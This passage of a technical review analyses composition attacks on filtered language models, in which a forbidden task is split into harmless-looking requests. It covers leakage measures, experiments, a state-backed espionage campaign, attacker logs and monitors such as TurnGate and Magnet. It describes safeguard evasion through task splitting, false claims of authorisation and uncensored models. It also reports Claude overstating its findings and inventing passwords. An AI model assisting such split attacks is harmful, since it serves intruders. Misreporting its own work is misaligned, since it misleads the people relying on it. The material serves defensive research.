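Let p_before be the probability that the attacker gives to the true answer before he uses the model, and p_after the probability he gives to it afterwards. The *impermissible information leakage* is

p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

Suppose an employee thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Ana earns 62,000, and the assistant's answers raise this to 90 per cent. With natural logarithms, the leakage is

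0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 1.98

If the answers only raise his belief from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent, it is

0.009 × ln(0.009 / 0.001) ≈ 0.02

His belief grows ninefold in both cases, so the logarithm alone would give 2.20 for each. Glukhov and colleagues multiply by the final belief because they don't regard the two cases as equally risky. Someone who gives the truth a probability of 0.9 per cent still has almost no reason to act on it.

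Another possible measure is whether the attacker's best guess is right, but this ignores changes in his confidence. If 62,000 was already his best guess at 40 per cent and the answers raise it to 95 per cent, his guess stays the same even though the leakage is 0.82.

The comparison with p_before is meant to capture the *marginal uplift*, which is how much more the attacker can achieve with the filtered model than without it. But Glukhov and colleagues compare him only with himself before the attack, not with someone who spent the same time searching elsewhere. If the company printed Ana's salary in its annual report, and an employee who hadn't read the report got the figure from the assistant, that would still count as a serious leak.

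The weighting also makes it harder to keep a running total. Suppose one answer raises the employee's belief in the truth from 0.1 per cent to 50 per cent, and a second raises it to 100 per cent. The two steps score 3.11 and 0.69, which add up to 3.80, but the whole change scores 6.91. A provider that scored each answer separately and added the scores would underestimate the leak. The scores do add up when averaged over all the answers the model might have given, so Glukhov and colleagues state their guarantees for averages.

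### Counting only the forbidden answers

Some questions have both harmless and forbidden answers. For example, an assistant may be allowed to tell staff that a project is on schedule but not that it is late. If an employee thinks the two are equally likely and the assistant tells him the project is on schedule, his uncertainty falls by ln 2, or 0.69. *Mutual information*, the standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another, would count this as leakage. Glukhov and colleagues don't count it, because the provider doesn't mind an attacker being sure of a permissible answer.

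Let A_q be the set of forbidden answers to the question q, and h a possible collection of replies from the model. The expected leakage is

Σ_h p(h) × Σ_(a in A_q) p(a | h) × log(p(a | h) / p(a))

The inner sum adds up the changes in belief about the forbidden answers, and the outer sum averages the result over the replies the attacker might receive. The formula for mutual information is the same except that its inner sum covers every answer.

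The measure also registers leaks through refusals, which a filter that checks only what the replies state would miss. If the assistant refuses to answer whenever the project is late, a refusal raises the employee's belief in "late" from 50 to 100 per cent, which scores 0.69. Refusals happen half the time, so the expected leakage is 0.35. The mutual information is 0.69.

For Ana's salary the two measures agree, because every possible answer to "What does Ana earn?" is a salary and therefore forbidden.

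### A limit for many answers

Glukhov and colleagues call a filter that limits the expected leakage an *information censorship mechanism*. The provider first chooses a set Φ of beliefs that attackers might start with. A mechanism is a (k, ε) information censorship mechanism for a forbidden question if no attacker with a starting belief in Φ can choose k requests whose replies have an expected leakage above ε. Differential privacy also uses ε as a limit, but there it applies to the effect of every possible result, not just to an average.

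Checking every possible set of k requests is impractical. Glukhov and colleagues therefore begin with a mechanism that keeps the expected leakage of each single answer at or below ε, and work out what this guarantees for k answers from separate conversations. Their composition theorem states that

leakage of k answers ≤ kε + D₂ + D₃ + ... + D_k

D_j measures how strongly the j-th answer depends on the earlier ones for someone who already knows the answer to the forbidden question. If all the D terms are zero, the provider can limit the total leak by limiting the leak from each answer. For example, 20 answers with a limit of 0.05 each can leak at most 1 in total.

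The two shares from the one-time pad show how much the D terms can matter. Measured as mutual information, each share of the four-digit secret leaks 0 bits, so kε is 0. But someone who knows the secret can calculate the second share from the first, when it could otherwise have been any of 16 equally likely strings. D₂ is therefore 4 bits, and the limit is

0 + 4 = 4 bits

The limit equals the actual leakage in this case, because the two shares together reveal all 4 bits. The leakage of single answers adds nothing to the limit.

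According to Glukhov and colleagues, the D terms vanish if, given the secret, the model's answers are fixed or independent of one another. They suggest this could hold when the model knows a single true value and every answer follows from it by a fixed rule. The payroll totals do not meet this condition, because the fixed rule the assistant uses to calculate them also depends on the salaries of Ana's four teammates.

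Suppose the attacker thinks that Ana earns one of 90 round thousands and that her teammates' total is one of 300 round thousands, with all combinations equally likely. The teammates' total alone reveals nothing about Ana's salary, and the total for all five reveals about 0.22 bits on average. Together they reveal everything, which is 6.5 bits. Someone who knew Ana's salary could work out either total from the other, so D₂ is log₂ 300, or 8.2 bits. Taking 0.22 as the limit for a single answer, the theorem gives

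2 × 0.22 + 8.23 ≈ 8.7 bits

This is correct but useless, because there are only 6.5 bits to learn. The provider would have to measure how strongly the answers to every possible set of requests depend on one another, which requires the search through combinations that the theorem was supposed to avoid.

### A gap in the proof

Glukhov and colleagues modelled their theorem on work by Nuradha and Goldfeld (2022), in *Pufferfish Privacy*. Pufferfish privacy generalises differential privacy by letting the designer specify both the facts to protect and the beliefs that attackers may start with. Its guarantees do not generally carry over from single releases to several, but Nuradha and Goldfeld proved that they do in a version based on mutual information. Glukhov and colleagues replaced mutual information with their own measure, which counts only forbidden answers, and as a result the theorem's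 limit can be too low.

For example, suppose the assistant may say that Ana is not about to be promoted, but must not reveal that she is. An attacker thinks that a promotion has a probability of 10 per cent. He then obtains two permitted answers that are the shares of a one-digit secret, 1 for a promotion and 0 for none. Each share alone leaks nothing, and together they settle the matter. With a probability of 0.1 he becomes certain of the promotion, so the expected leakage is

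0.1 × ln(1 / 0.1) ≈ 0.23

The limit in the theorem consists only of D₂. Calculated for the forbidden answer alone, as the proof defines it, this is

0.1 × ln 2 ≈ 0.07

The actual leakage is more than three times the supposed maximum.

The last step of the proof is wrong in both the preprint and the conference version. It requires a certain sum to be zero or more, and justifies this by equating the sum with the mutual information between the new answer and the earlier ones, which is never negative. But mutual information requires a sum over all answers to the forbidden question, and this sum covers only the forbidden answers, so it can be negative.

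A provider can avoid the problem by using ordinary mutual information throughout. In the promotion example, the limit is then ln 2, or 0.69. The expected leakage about forbidden answers is never larger than the mutual information, so limiting the mutual information also limits the expected leakage. But the provider then has to restrict harmless information too, such as the news that no promotion is planned.

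### Withholding answers at random

In the main text of the preprint, Glukhov and colleagues describe a mechanism that meets their definition for single answers. They call it *randomised response*, after a technique that protects people who answer sensitive survey questions. The mechanism passes the model's answer with probability t and otherwise returns a safe text, such as an empty string. Let L be the largest expected leakage that any single unfiltered answer can cause. The provider then sets

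t = ε / L, or t = 1 if ε is larger than L

Unlike the refusals about the late project, an empty reply gives nothing away, because chance alone decides when the user gets one.

Suppose L is 1, and the provider wants the total leakage over 20 answers to be at most 1. If the D terms are zero, each answer may leak 1/20, so

t = 0.05 / 1 = 5 per cent

Like the attacker, the manager who needs a total for her budget would get an empty reply 95 per cent of the time. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that the chance of a real answer "can become quite low". In the conference version, they moved the mechanism to an appendix and dropped it from their list of contributions.

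Even at 5 per cent, the protection is weaker than it looks. If a single answer is enough to reveal the secret, an attacker who makes the same request 20 times succeeds with a probability of

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

This doesn't violate the guarantee, because a total budget of 1 allows as much leakage as one complete answer. To reduce the attacker's chance of success to 1 per cent, the provider could answer only about one request in 2,000.

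With secret shares, the mechanism may offer no protection. If each permitted answer leaks nothing to someone who has no other share, L is 0, the provider sets t to 1, and the attacker receives both shares.

The provider could prevent this by including in Φ an attacker who already holds one of the shares. For that attacker, the other share leaks the whole secret, so L is large and t is small. But a provider that included every imaginable attacker would have to withhold nearly every answer, a problem the mosaic theory also has.

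### What innocent users lose

Randomised response reduces the usefulness of every answer by the same proportion. Other mechanisms might be more selective, so Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit for any mechanism that leaks at most ε per answer.

They define the usefulness of an answer as the mutual information between it and what the innocent user wants to know. Call the user's question u and the forbidden question w. Then

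usefulness ≤ ε + H(u | w) + R

H(u | w) is the uncertainty about u that remains once someone knows the answer to w. R is the information the model's answer gives about permissible answers to w. If the provider has several forbidden questions, or considers several starting beliefs, the combination with the lowest total sets the limit.

Suppose a colleague only needs to know which of three equally likely pay bands Ana is in. Her exact salary determines her band, so H(u | w) is 0. R is also 0, because the question about her salary has no permissible answers. If ε is 0.05 nats, the assistant can give the colleague at most 0.05 of the 1.10 nats (ln 3) he needs, which is less than 5 per cent.

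Another employee wants to know when the canteen opens. Ana's salary has no bearing on this, so H(u | w) equals all of his uncertainty, and the limit allows a complete answer.

The loss therefore falls on people whose questions overlap with a forbidden one. Adding questions to the forbidden list can lower the limit but never raise it. The result doesn't show that any mechanism can reach the limit, and it concerns only one answer at a time. Knowing Ana's salary doesn't reveal what her teammates earn, so the limit allows the manager a complete answer about their total. The result doesn't cover what the manager would lose if the provider also restricted combinations of answers.

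### What the provider would have to know

To use the framework, a provider has to know what attackers believe before they start. In Glukhov and colleagues' experiment, the attacker was a language model answering multiple-choice questions, so they could read its starting beliefs from the probability it gave each option. A provider can't do that with its customers, so it has to guess which starting beliefs to include in Φ.

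A narrow choice of Φ can be dangerous. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) constructs a mechanism that leaks nothing when used once but will probably expose the whole database when used again. Suppose a company wants to hide whether most of its staff got a pay rise. It publishes two complete payrolls, one on the left in which most people got a rise and one on the right in which most did not. One payroll is real, and the other is invented, chosen at random from those the attacker would consider plausible.

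The attacker can't tell which payroll is real, so his belief about the pay rises stays the same. Impermissible information leakage would also be zero, since it compares only his beliefs about that question. If the company releases the real payroll again with a different invented one, he can identify the real payroll because it appears both times, and then read everybody's salary.

Bai and colleagues call their examples pathological, and no company would publish its payroll in this way. But they also prove that leakage adds up in proportion to the number of releases only if a Pufferfish mechanism satisfies extra conditions similar to those of differential privacy. Limiting how far a chosen set of attackers can change their beliefs is not enough. Nuradha and Goldfeld point out that allowing for every possible starting belief leads back to the worst-case standard of differential privacy.

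The provider also has to list the forbidden questions and their forbidden answers. This is easy for a multiple-choice question with one correct option. Glukhov and colleagues define A_q broadly enough that it can contain every text that conveys the forbidden knowledge. For a question about the company's strategy, A_q would include every accurate description of the strategy in any wording, and nobody has a practical way to add up an attacker's beliefs about all of them. Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem by giving the attacker a short list of options that includes the correct one, but a real attacker may not have such a list.

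In the theorems, "belief" means the belief of a perfect reasoner, who draws every conclusion that his information supports. The proofs show that he can't increase the expected leakage by processing the answers further. In the experiment, it means the belief of a real attacker, whether a person or a language model, who may become much more confident just by thinking for longer. He may also benefit from an answer that only does some reasoning for him, such as a long calculation from figures he already has, though a perfect reasoner would gain nothing from it. The measured leakage therefore depends on the skill of the attacker chosen for the test, and a provider can't simply use it as ε in the theorem.

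A worst-case guarantee for a general-purpose assistant seems unachievable on these terms. The measure is easier to defend as a test. A provider can choose a set of questions, give a particular attacker access to the model, and measure how much the attacker's answers improve. The result applies only to those questions and that attacker, and a more skilful attacker might gain more.

### Other measurements of leakage

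Researchers can avoid the problem of the unknown starting belief by choosing the secret at random. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) told eight commercial models to keep a random number secret, then gave them ordinary, unrelated requests. All eight refused to reveal the number when asked directly. The researchers then trained a small model to guess the number from the harmless replies. For Claude Opus 4.6, it guessed all four digits of a four-digit number in 82 per cent of cases, compared with one in 10,000 by chance. For two of the eight models, it did no better than chance on four-digit numbers.

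The 82 per cent is the share of guesses that were correct, not a value of the measure that Glukhov and colleagues proposed. The secret was a random number placed in the model's instructions, and unlike a skill or a strategy, a random number has a known set of possible values. The results are lower limits because the attacker saw only the text of the replies, and someone with access to the model's internal workings might recover more.

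*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) uses mutual information to estimate how many requests an attacker needs. If each request leaks I bits and he will accept an error rate of δ, the minimum is

N = log₂(1/δ) / I

For an error rate of 1 per cent, an attacker needs at least 14 requests if each answer leaks half a bit, or 133 if each leaks a twentieth of a bit. In tests with seven language models, the number of requests came close to this prediction. The attacks were jailbreaks and attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions or restore knowledge that developers had removed. None of these is a composition attack. For composition attacks, the formula would mislead a provider that measured I, the leak per answer, from single answers. Each share of a one-time pad leaks 0 bits on its own, so the formula would give an infinite N, the number of requests, although two are enough.

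Sun and colleagues credit Glukhov and colleagues with a formal account of how combinations of answers leak information, but in their own experiments they judge an attack by whether the assembled program works. That test suits programming tasks better than measuring a change in belief about a fixed list of answers.

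## What experiments and incidents show

### A small model questions a larger one

Glukhov and colleagues tested their measure on multiple-choice questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which researchers use as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. Domain experts did not regard its questions and answers as explicitly dangerous, but a cautious filter may still block them. The team kept 744 questions that at least one of two safety filters flagged, so asking them outright would have got no reply.

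The attacker was a small language model such as Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It sent at most six requests per question to a model with 70 or 72 billion parameters, and filters checked both the requests and the answers. Glukhov and colleagues recorded the probability the attacker gave to the correct option before and after these exchanges. They then repeated the test with PAIR, a jailbreak in which one model keeps rewriting a prompt until another model answers it.

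On average, the small model learned more by splitting the questions than by using the jailbreak. Splitting also triggered the filters less often and took less time. The attack still worked on a model that had undergone *unlearning*, extra training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, but the unlearning had removed only part of that knowledge. The model still answered 44 per cent of the collection's biology questions correctly, compared with 82 per cent before unlearning, and guessing would have scored about 25 per cent. The researchers had not tried to remove its knowledge of chemistry.

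The conference version presents these leakage results as charts. In their preprint, Glukhov and colleagues gave exact averages for a smaller experiment with biology and chemistry questions and a single filter model:

| Attacker's model | Subject | Leakage, split questions | Leakage, jailbreak | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Biology | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.034 |
| Mistral 7B | Chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.317 |
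| Llama 3.1 8B | Biology | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.006 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.0004 |

If an attacker starts by guessing among four options, a leakage of 0.95 means their certainty rises from 25 to about 81 per cent. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two methods were equally good, so the gap in the second row could easily be due to chance. The filter flagged an average of 0.34 exchanges per biology question when the Mistral model split the questions, and 1.15 when the model used the jailbreak.

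These averages may overstate what the attacker learned, because the measure hardly counts answers that misled it. A rise in the attacker's belief in the right answer from 1 to 90 per cent scores 4.05, while a fall from 90 to 1 per cent scores −0.04. An attacker that made both changes equally often would average about 2, although it would be right no more often than before. The conference version also reports how many wrong first answers became right, but that figure leaves out right answers that became wrong.

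The small models often failed even with a short list of options. Some of their subquestions lacked the context needed to answer them, and others repeated the original question. Glukhov and colleagues suspect that some purely factual questions cannot be divided well, and they found more of these in chemistry than in biology.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the larger model's knowledge and how much from splitting the question. A control in which the small model answered its own subquestions would separate the two effects.

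### A strong model that refuses and a weak one that doesn't

Jones and colleagues included such a control when they tested combinations of a strong model and a weak one. In one test, the goal was a working program with a deliberate security flaw. They used 100 programming tasks with three possible flaws each, which made 300 cases.

The strong models, three versions of Claude 3, nearly always refused. Most of the weak models complied but often couldn't write a working program. In the combined condition, the strong model did the difficult, harmless part and the weak model did the rest. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the attack succeeded, with Claude 3 Opus as the strong model.

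| Weak model | Alone, whole task | Alone, split task | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0 | 3.3 | 42.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 17.0 | 49.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3 | 16.3 | 31.3 |

Splitting the task didn't help much when the same weak model did every step, and it made Mistral and Mixtral less successful. The gains in the last column therefore came from the strong model's work. These gains vary widely, and Mixtral's was only 6 points, about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

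Jones and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether each program worked and contained the flaw, because experts would have been too expensive for 12,000 outputs. They acknowledge this as a limitation, and also that the tasks were artificial. Claude 3 Opus wrote the tasks, which may have made them easier for it to solve. Neither problem is likely to explain a rise from 3 to 43 per cent, but either could matter for a difference of 6 points.

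This experiment and the one by Glukhov and colleagues used models from 2023 and 2024. They are useful as history and for their designs, but their success rates don't measure how current models would perform.

### Agents that receive a task in steps

The best evidence about more recent models comes from DecompBench, a set of 253 agent tasks that Kothamasu and colleagues designed so that each can be split into harmless-looking steps, six on average. For the revised version of their paper, they tested seven agents, including ones based on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both released in 2026.

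Each agent received every task once as a whole and once as separate steps. The researchers cleared the agent's conversation after each step, so only its changes to files, databases and other services carried over. They counted a task as complete only if the agent had met every condition on a list, such as adding a particular row to a database. The table shows percentages of tasks.

| Outcome | Six of the agents | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
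|---|---|---|
| Refused the whole task | 88.3 to 96.4 | 23.8 |
| Refused at least one step of the split task | 5.5 to 16.6 | 1.8 |
| Completed the whole task | at most 2.8 | 15.7 |
| Completed the split task | 42.7 to 68.3 | 32.0 |

Most of the steps seem to have been harmless as worded. The three guard models passed nearly all of them, and human judgments matched theirs on 95 to 99 per cent of a sample of 150. But the guard models checked only the wording of each request, and some requests depended on files that earlier steps had created. A filter that also checked those files might have stopped more of the attacks.

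Splitting a task raises the completion rate both by reducing refusals and by making the task easier to carry out. The results for Qwen3-Coder-30B allow a rough separation of the two effects. Of the tasks it didn't refuse, it completed 21 per cent when they were whole (15.7 of every 76.2) and 33 per cent when they were split (32.0 of every 98.2). Fewer refusals can't explain that increase. For the other six agents, which almost stopped refusing, the drop in refusals probably mattered more.

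Errors by the automated grader can't explain the results either. Software checked three-quarters of the conditions directly, and GPT-4o judged the others wholly or in part. One of the researchers reviewed 150 of GPT-4o's verdicts and agreed with 91 per cent of them. Each task had only about one condition that GPT-4o judged, so its errors could shift the completion rates by several points, but not from under 3 per cent to over 40.

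The selection of tasks is a more serious limitation, because Kothamasu and colleagues designed every task in DecompBench to divide cleanly. When they ran three of the agents on MT-AgentRisk, a collection of existing tasks spread over several turns, the agents refused 7.4 to 24.4 per cent of the tasks once split, compared with 1.8 to 6.2 per cent in DecompBench. Nearly half of the DecompBench tasks also fall into two of its eight categories, tampering with audit records and financial crime.

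Agents usually failed split tasks because they couldn't do the work. Refusals accounted for 3 to 32 per cent of failures, depending on the agent. Newer models were not always more useful to the attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer split tasks than the smaller GPT-5 mini, and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer than Claude Haiku 4.5. Kothamasu and colleagues read the agents' work and attributed this to "overthinking" rather than greater caution. If that is right, better agents could complete more of these tasks even if they refuse just as often.

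### What the attacker could do without the filtered model

An attack's success rate does not measure how much the filtered model contributed, because the attacker may have had another way to get the same result. That contribution, called marginal uplift, depends heavily on which alternative the model is compared with.

Jones and colleagues emphasise the rise to 43 per cent for Llama 2 70B. But an attacker who can choose his weak model would not choose one that succeeds 3 per cent of the time. His best result without Claude was 25.3 per cent, with Mixtral, and his best result with Claude was 49.7 per cent, with Mistral 7B. The uplift for this attacker is

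49.7 − 25.3 = 24.4 percentage points

That is still substantial, since it nearly doubles his success rate, but it is well below the 39 points for Llama 2 70B.

Kothamasu and colleagues addressed the objection by testing a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its tendency to refuse removed. It refused none of the 253 whole tasks but also completed none, so a weak model without safeguards was not enough to do them. The researchers didn't give it the split tasks. It might have completed some of those, because splitting made the tasks easier for Qwen3-Coder-30B.

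Two of the seven agents in the main test also use models with *open weights*, which anyone with suitable computers can download and run without a provider's filter. The agent using Qwen3-Coder-30B completed 32.0 per cent of the split tasks, and the one using GLM-5.3 completed at least 42.7 per cent. The most successful agent completed 68.3 per cent, at most 26 percentage points more than the GLM-5.3 agent. An attacker without the expensive hardware that GLM-5.3 needs would gain more from a provider's service.

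*Divide, Consult, Conquer* (2026) studies frontier models under an added safety policy that makes them withhold some of what they can do. It measures how much of that withheld capability someone can recover by consulting the models on separate subtasks.

None of the three experiments described above compared the filtered model with a web search. This matters most for the multiple-choice questions, because answers that experts don't consider explicitly dangerous may well be in textbooks and published papers. If the small model could have found them there, the filtered model added little. A search engine would be less useful in DecompBench, where the attacker wants someone to change records in a database, and no help with Ana's salary, which is only in the company's own system.

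The objection also looks weaker if one counts time and effort. Jones and colleagues say an attacker gains from combining models when he needs an automatic method or when the task is beyond any human. They mainly studied the first case. A competent programmer could write one of their 300 programs himself, but he might not want to write thousands. The uplift in such cases is the labour he saves, which a test of whether he could produce a single example would not measure.

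### An espionage campaign

Kothamasu and colleagues cite an espionage campaign as a sign that attackers are already dividing tasks in this way. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

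The group's software split its operations into technical tasks, and according to Anthropic each looked legitimate in isolation. Separate Claude agents carried out the tasks without access to the wider plan. In this respect the campaign resembles a composition attack.

But Anthropic says "the key" to getting Claude to take part was the operators' claim that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing their clients' defences. Such a test is permissible only if the system's owner has agreed to it, and here the owners had not. A filter with this information could have refused individual tasks. An employee who pretends to be a manager to get a figure from the payroll assistant is using the same kind of deception, which would work even if he needed only one answer. The campaign therefore combined deception with task splitting, and Anthropic's account doesn't show how far the group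 would have got with only one of them.

Dividing up the task also didn't keep the campaign hidden. At its peak, the group was making thousands of requests, several per second, and its sustained activity eventually led to detection. Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them over the following ten days. Anthropic could observe only the use of its own models, so its report can't show whether the group also pooled answers from other services.

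Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, which supports the point about saved labour. The group still had to check the results, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that didn't work.

### Logs from attackers' computers

In August 2026, Talos, Cisco's threat research group, published *Keep going bro, you've got this*, which covers a much wider range of attackers. Talos researchers collected logs of attackers' requests to AI programming tools, which the attackers had left on computers.

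Talos found that attackers had evaded safeguards by splitting risky work across several sessions and files, but most of the other methods it found were simpler. Often an attacker only had to falsely claim to own the target system, or say that he was taking part in a security competition or bug bounty programme. Mascellino's (2026) news report on the study, *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, put splitting in its headline. Talos describes it third, after those simpler methods, and gives no figures for how often each method succeeded.

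The clearest example is a toolkit called Hephaestus, which ran attacks without human supervision. Its makers divided the work among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the full objective. Talos considers this division the toolkit's main method of evasion and found little to no evidence that the models had refused. The operators broke into several systems, mainly in South-East Asia. As with GTG-1002, splitting the work was not the only thing that helped them, because they also used neutral wording to hide the purpose of their requests.

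The logs come from attackers who carelessly left them behind, and more careful ones may work differently. Talos also couldn't always tell criminals from legitimate security testers, who make many of the same requests. In some of these unclear cases, the model would not continue without proof of permission.

Talos concludes that what attackers achieve with AI depends largely on the skill they already have. Novices produced working tools with limited functions and could do little to improve them, while skilled attackers built far more capable systems. This fits the idea that people who combine a model's answers have to supply the structure themselves, although Talos was describing AI use in general, not only task splitting.

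The experiments suggest that a model can take over some of this work. GPT-4o split the DecompBench tasks, but these were designed to be divisible. The small models in the experiment by Glukhov and colleagues had to split ordinary questions, and they often did it badly. A novice who left the splitting to a model might not notice that a subquestion made no sense without its context, as an expert probably would.

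Some attackers did not need to split up a forbidden request. Talos describes one who spent a long time trying to persuade a model to look for weaknesses in an app. The model's refusals delayed him until he switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly.

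## Monitors that judge requests and answers together

Anthropic identified the espionage campaign by piecing together evidence from separate agent sessions, as Brown, Bhargav and colleagues note in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026). To stop a composition attack, a monitor has to piece together the evidence before the system sends the last part of the forbidden answer, and it can use only the records it is given.

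### How much a monitor reads at once

The least context a monitor can add to an answer is the request that produced it. This is enough to interpret a coded answer, but each payroll total looks as innocent with its request as it does alone. A monitor that reads the whole conversation can catch an employee who asks for both totals in it. If he opens a new conversation for the second total, the monitor needs his account history. If a friend asks for it from her own account, the monitor needs to compare traffic across accounts.

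A provider cannot apply this monitoring to requests that people send to other services. Within its own service, it has to guess which accounts to group together, and Sun and colleagues warn that merging unrelated harmless requests can make them look harmful. For example, two managers budgeting for overlapping teams could look like one person working out an employee's salary.

These boundaries can affect how often an attack succeeds. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, gave nine models two harmful tasks, one concerning phishing and one an improvised weapon, and counted an attempt as successful if it produced at least half the items on a checklist. On average, 18.7 per cent of attempts succeeded when one request contained the whole task, 26 per cent when the steps came one by one in a single conversation, and 37.4 per cent when each step went to a new agent. For some models, splitting the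 task made little difference.

### An answer with its request

The exchange classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++* checks the request first, then reads the answer in batches as the model writes it. This helps with coded answers and can expose requests whose purpose is hard to recognise until the model begins to answer.

Reading every answer this way cost 50 per cent more computing than the two separate classifiers it replaced. Anthropic reduced the cost by checking in two stages. In the final system, a probe of the model's internal states screens all the traffic and passes about 5.5 per cent of it to a separate classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for the job. The system then combines the two scores and refuses the exchange if the result is too high. If the cost of the two older classifiers is 100, the single exchange classifier costs 150 and the final system 3.5. (These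 figures compare safeguards with one another, not with the cost of running the main model.)

The final system had a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent in a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. That figure includes both correct and mistaken refusals, so the false-alarm rate can't be higher. People trying to defeat the system found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. But they were looking for jailbreaks, so the result provides little evidence about composition attacks.

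### A running judgement over the conversation

Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed a *sequential monitor* in 2025. After each new request, a language model reads all the user's requests so far and judges whether they add up to something harmful. In the payroll case, it would pass the request for the total of five. If the request for the other four came in the same conversation, the monitor would read both and could detect that they differ only by Ana.

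The monitor doesn't read the answers, so it can't distinguish a conversation in which the assistant gave exact totals from one in which it gave only vague ones. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, regard this as a basic limitation. A monitor that can't see what the model is about to reveal has to block some conversations that would have stayed harmless or allow some that will become harmful.

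### Checking whether the next answer completes the result

Shen and colleagues built a monitor called TurnGate that holds back each answer until it has made a decision. It reads the earlier conversation, the new request and the proposed answer, and then either passes the answer or replaces it with a refusal. It is meant to block at the *closure turn* t\*, which for a harmful goal g is

t\* = the first turn t at which Suff(xₜ, g) = 1

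Here xₜ is everything TurnGate reads at turn t, and Suff equals 1 if that information is enough for a capable person to achieve g. If it is never enough, t\* is infinite and TurnGate should never block. In the payroll conversation, the first total alone is not enough, but it would be when combined with the answer "238,000" to the second request. TurnGate could let through the answer "under 250,000", because an employee who knows the first total would learn only that Ana earns more than 50,000.

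A model's own refusals are no substitute for such a check. Liao and colleagues split harmful tasks into harmless-looking questions. GPT-5.2 partly refused 19 per cent of these questions, but the results assembled from its answers still compared well with those from other models.

To train and test TurnGate, Shen and colleagues had an attack program hold 8,000 conversations about forbidden goals in chemistry and computer security. Each conversation ended when an evaluator judged that the attacker had enough information. They added 8,000 harmless conversations with similar vocabulary. The table shows results on the held-out test data, as percentages of conversations.

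| Monitor | Harmless, passed | Attack, missed | Attack, blocked early | Attack, blocked at t\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Sequential monitor with Qwen3-4B | 89.8 | 83.1 | 8.6 | 8.3 |
| Sequential monitor with GPT-5.2 | 64.8 | 41.2 | 29.6 | 29.2 |
| GPT-5.2 reading answers too | 82.6 | 78.7 | 7.3 | 13.9 |
| TurnGate | 83.4 | 17.7 | 40.9 | 41.4 |

TurnGate stopped about 82 per cent of the attacks and blocked 16.6 per cent of the harmless conversations. The false-alarm rate would probably be lower in ordinary traffic, because Shen and colleagues chose harmless conversations that were easy to mistake for attacks.

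The results don't show that TurnGate does better because it reads the answers. GPT-5.2 missed nearly twice as many attacks when it read the answers as when it read only the requests, although it also raised fewer false alarms. TurnGate's advantage may come mostly from its training on conversations with labelled closure turns. Separating the two effects would have required training a version of TurnGate that read only requests.

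TurnGate missed 50 per cent of computer security attacks when it had trained only on chemistry, compared with 21 per cent after training on computer security. In a live test, an attack program that could react to refusals and try again reached its goal in 26 per cent of cases when it had the fewest attempts, and in up to 68 per cent when it had five times as many.

TurnGate is a small model with 4 billion parameters, and Shen and colleagues describe the delay it adds as negligible. But it can only judge a finished answer, so users have to wait for the whole text.

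Because TurnGate reads the answer before it decides, its refusals can also reveal the answer, as in database auditing. In the payroll case, a refusal reveals nothing about the second total if TurnGate would block an exact figure whatever the amount. A monitor that reads only requests doesn't have this problem.

### A ledger of capabilities

TurnGate judges a single conversation. Magnet, which Isak and Dressman propose, covers all of an account's conversations. It keeps a ledger of what the account has obtained, so it doesn't have to reread the conversations each time.

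Experts first divide each kind of attack into the capabilities it requires. After each conversation, a language model reads the assistant's answers, but not the user's requests, and records a 1 for every listed capability they contain and a 0 for every other. Magnet combines the records so that a 1 stays in the ledger permanently. For the forbidden pay ranking, the list might contain three capabilities:

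| Conversation | Read a table | Sort it by a column | Print names |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ledger | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The account has two of the three capabilities. Magnet flags an account when the share of capabilities it has reaches a threshold the provider chooses. Isak and Dressman leave out the user's requests because people can easily misstate their intentions, while the answers show what the user received.

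The researchers tested Magnet on 336 scenarios made from their own attack runs and public conversations with ChatGPT. It found 75.0 per cent of the attacks. A detector that judged each conversation separately found 44.6 per cent, and one that kept the 20 most suspicious messages from an account's history found 72.0 per cent. With so few scenarios, the small gap between Magnet and the detector that kept 20 messages could be due to chance.

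Isak and Dressman don't report a false-alarm rate for Magnet, but one can estimate it from the F1 score they give, 84.0 per cent. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of attacks found and the share of flags that are correct, so about 95.5 per cent of Magnet's flags must be correct. They describe the test set as balanced. If that means half of the scenarios were attacks, Magnet flagged about 6 of the 168 harmless ones, or 3.6 per cent. They describe the amount of text that the language model has to process as moderate.

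The rate could be much higher for accounts with long histories, because Magnet never removes a 1 from the ledger. Suppose each conversation of an ordinary programmer has a 1 per cent chance of producing each of the three functions, independently of the others. After 20 conversations, the chance that he has all three is

(1 − 0.99²⁰)³ ≈ 0.6 per cent

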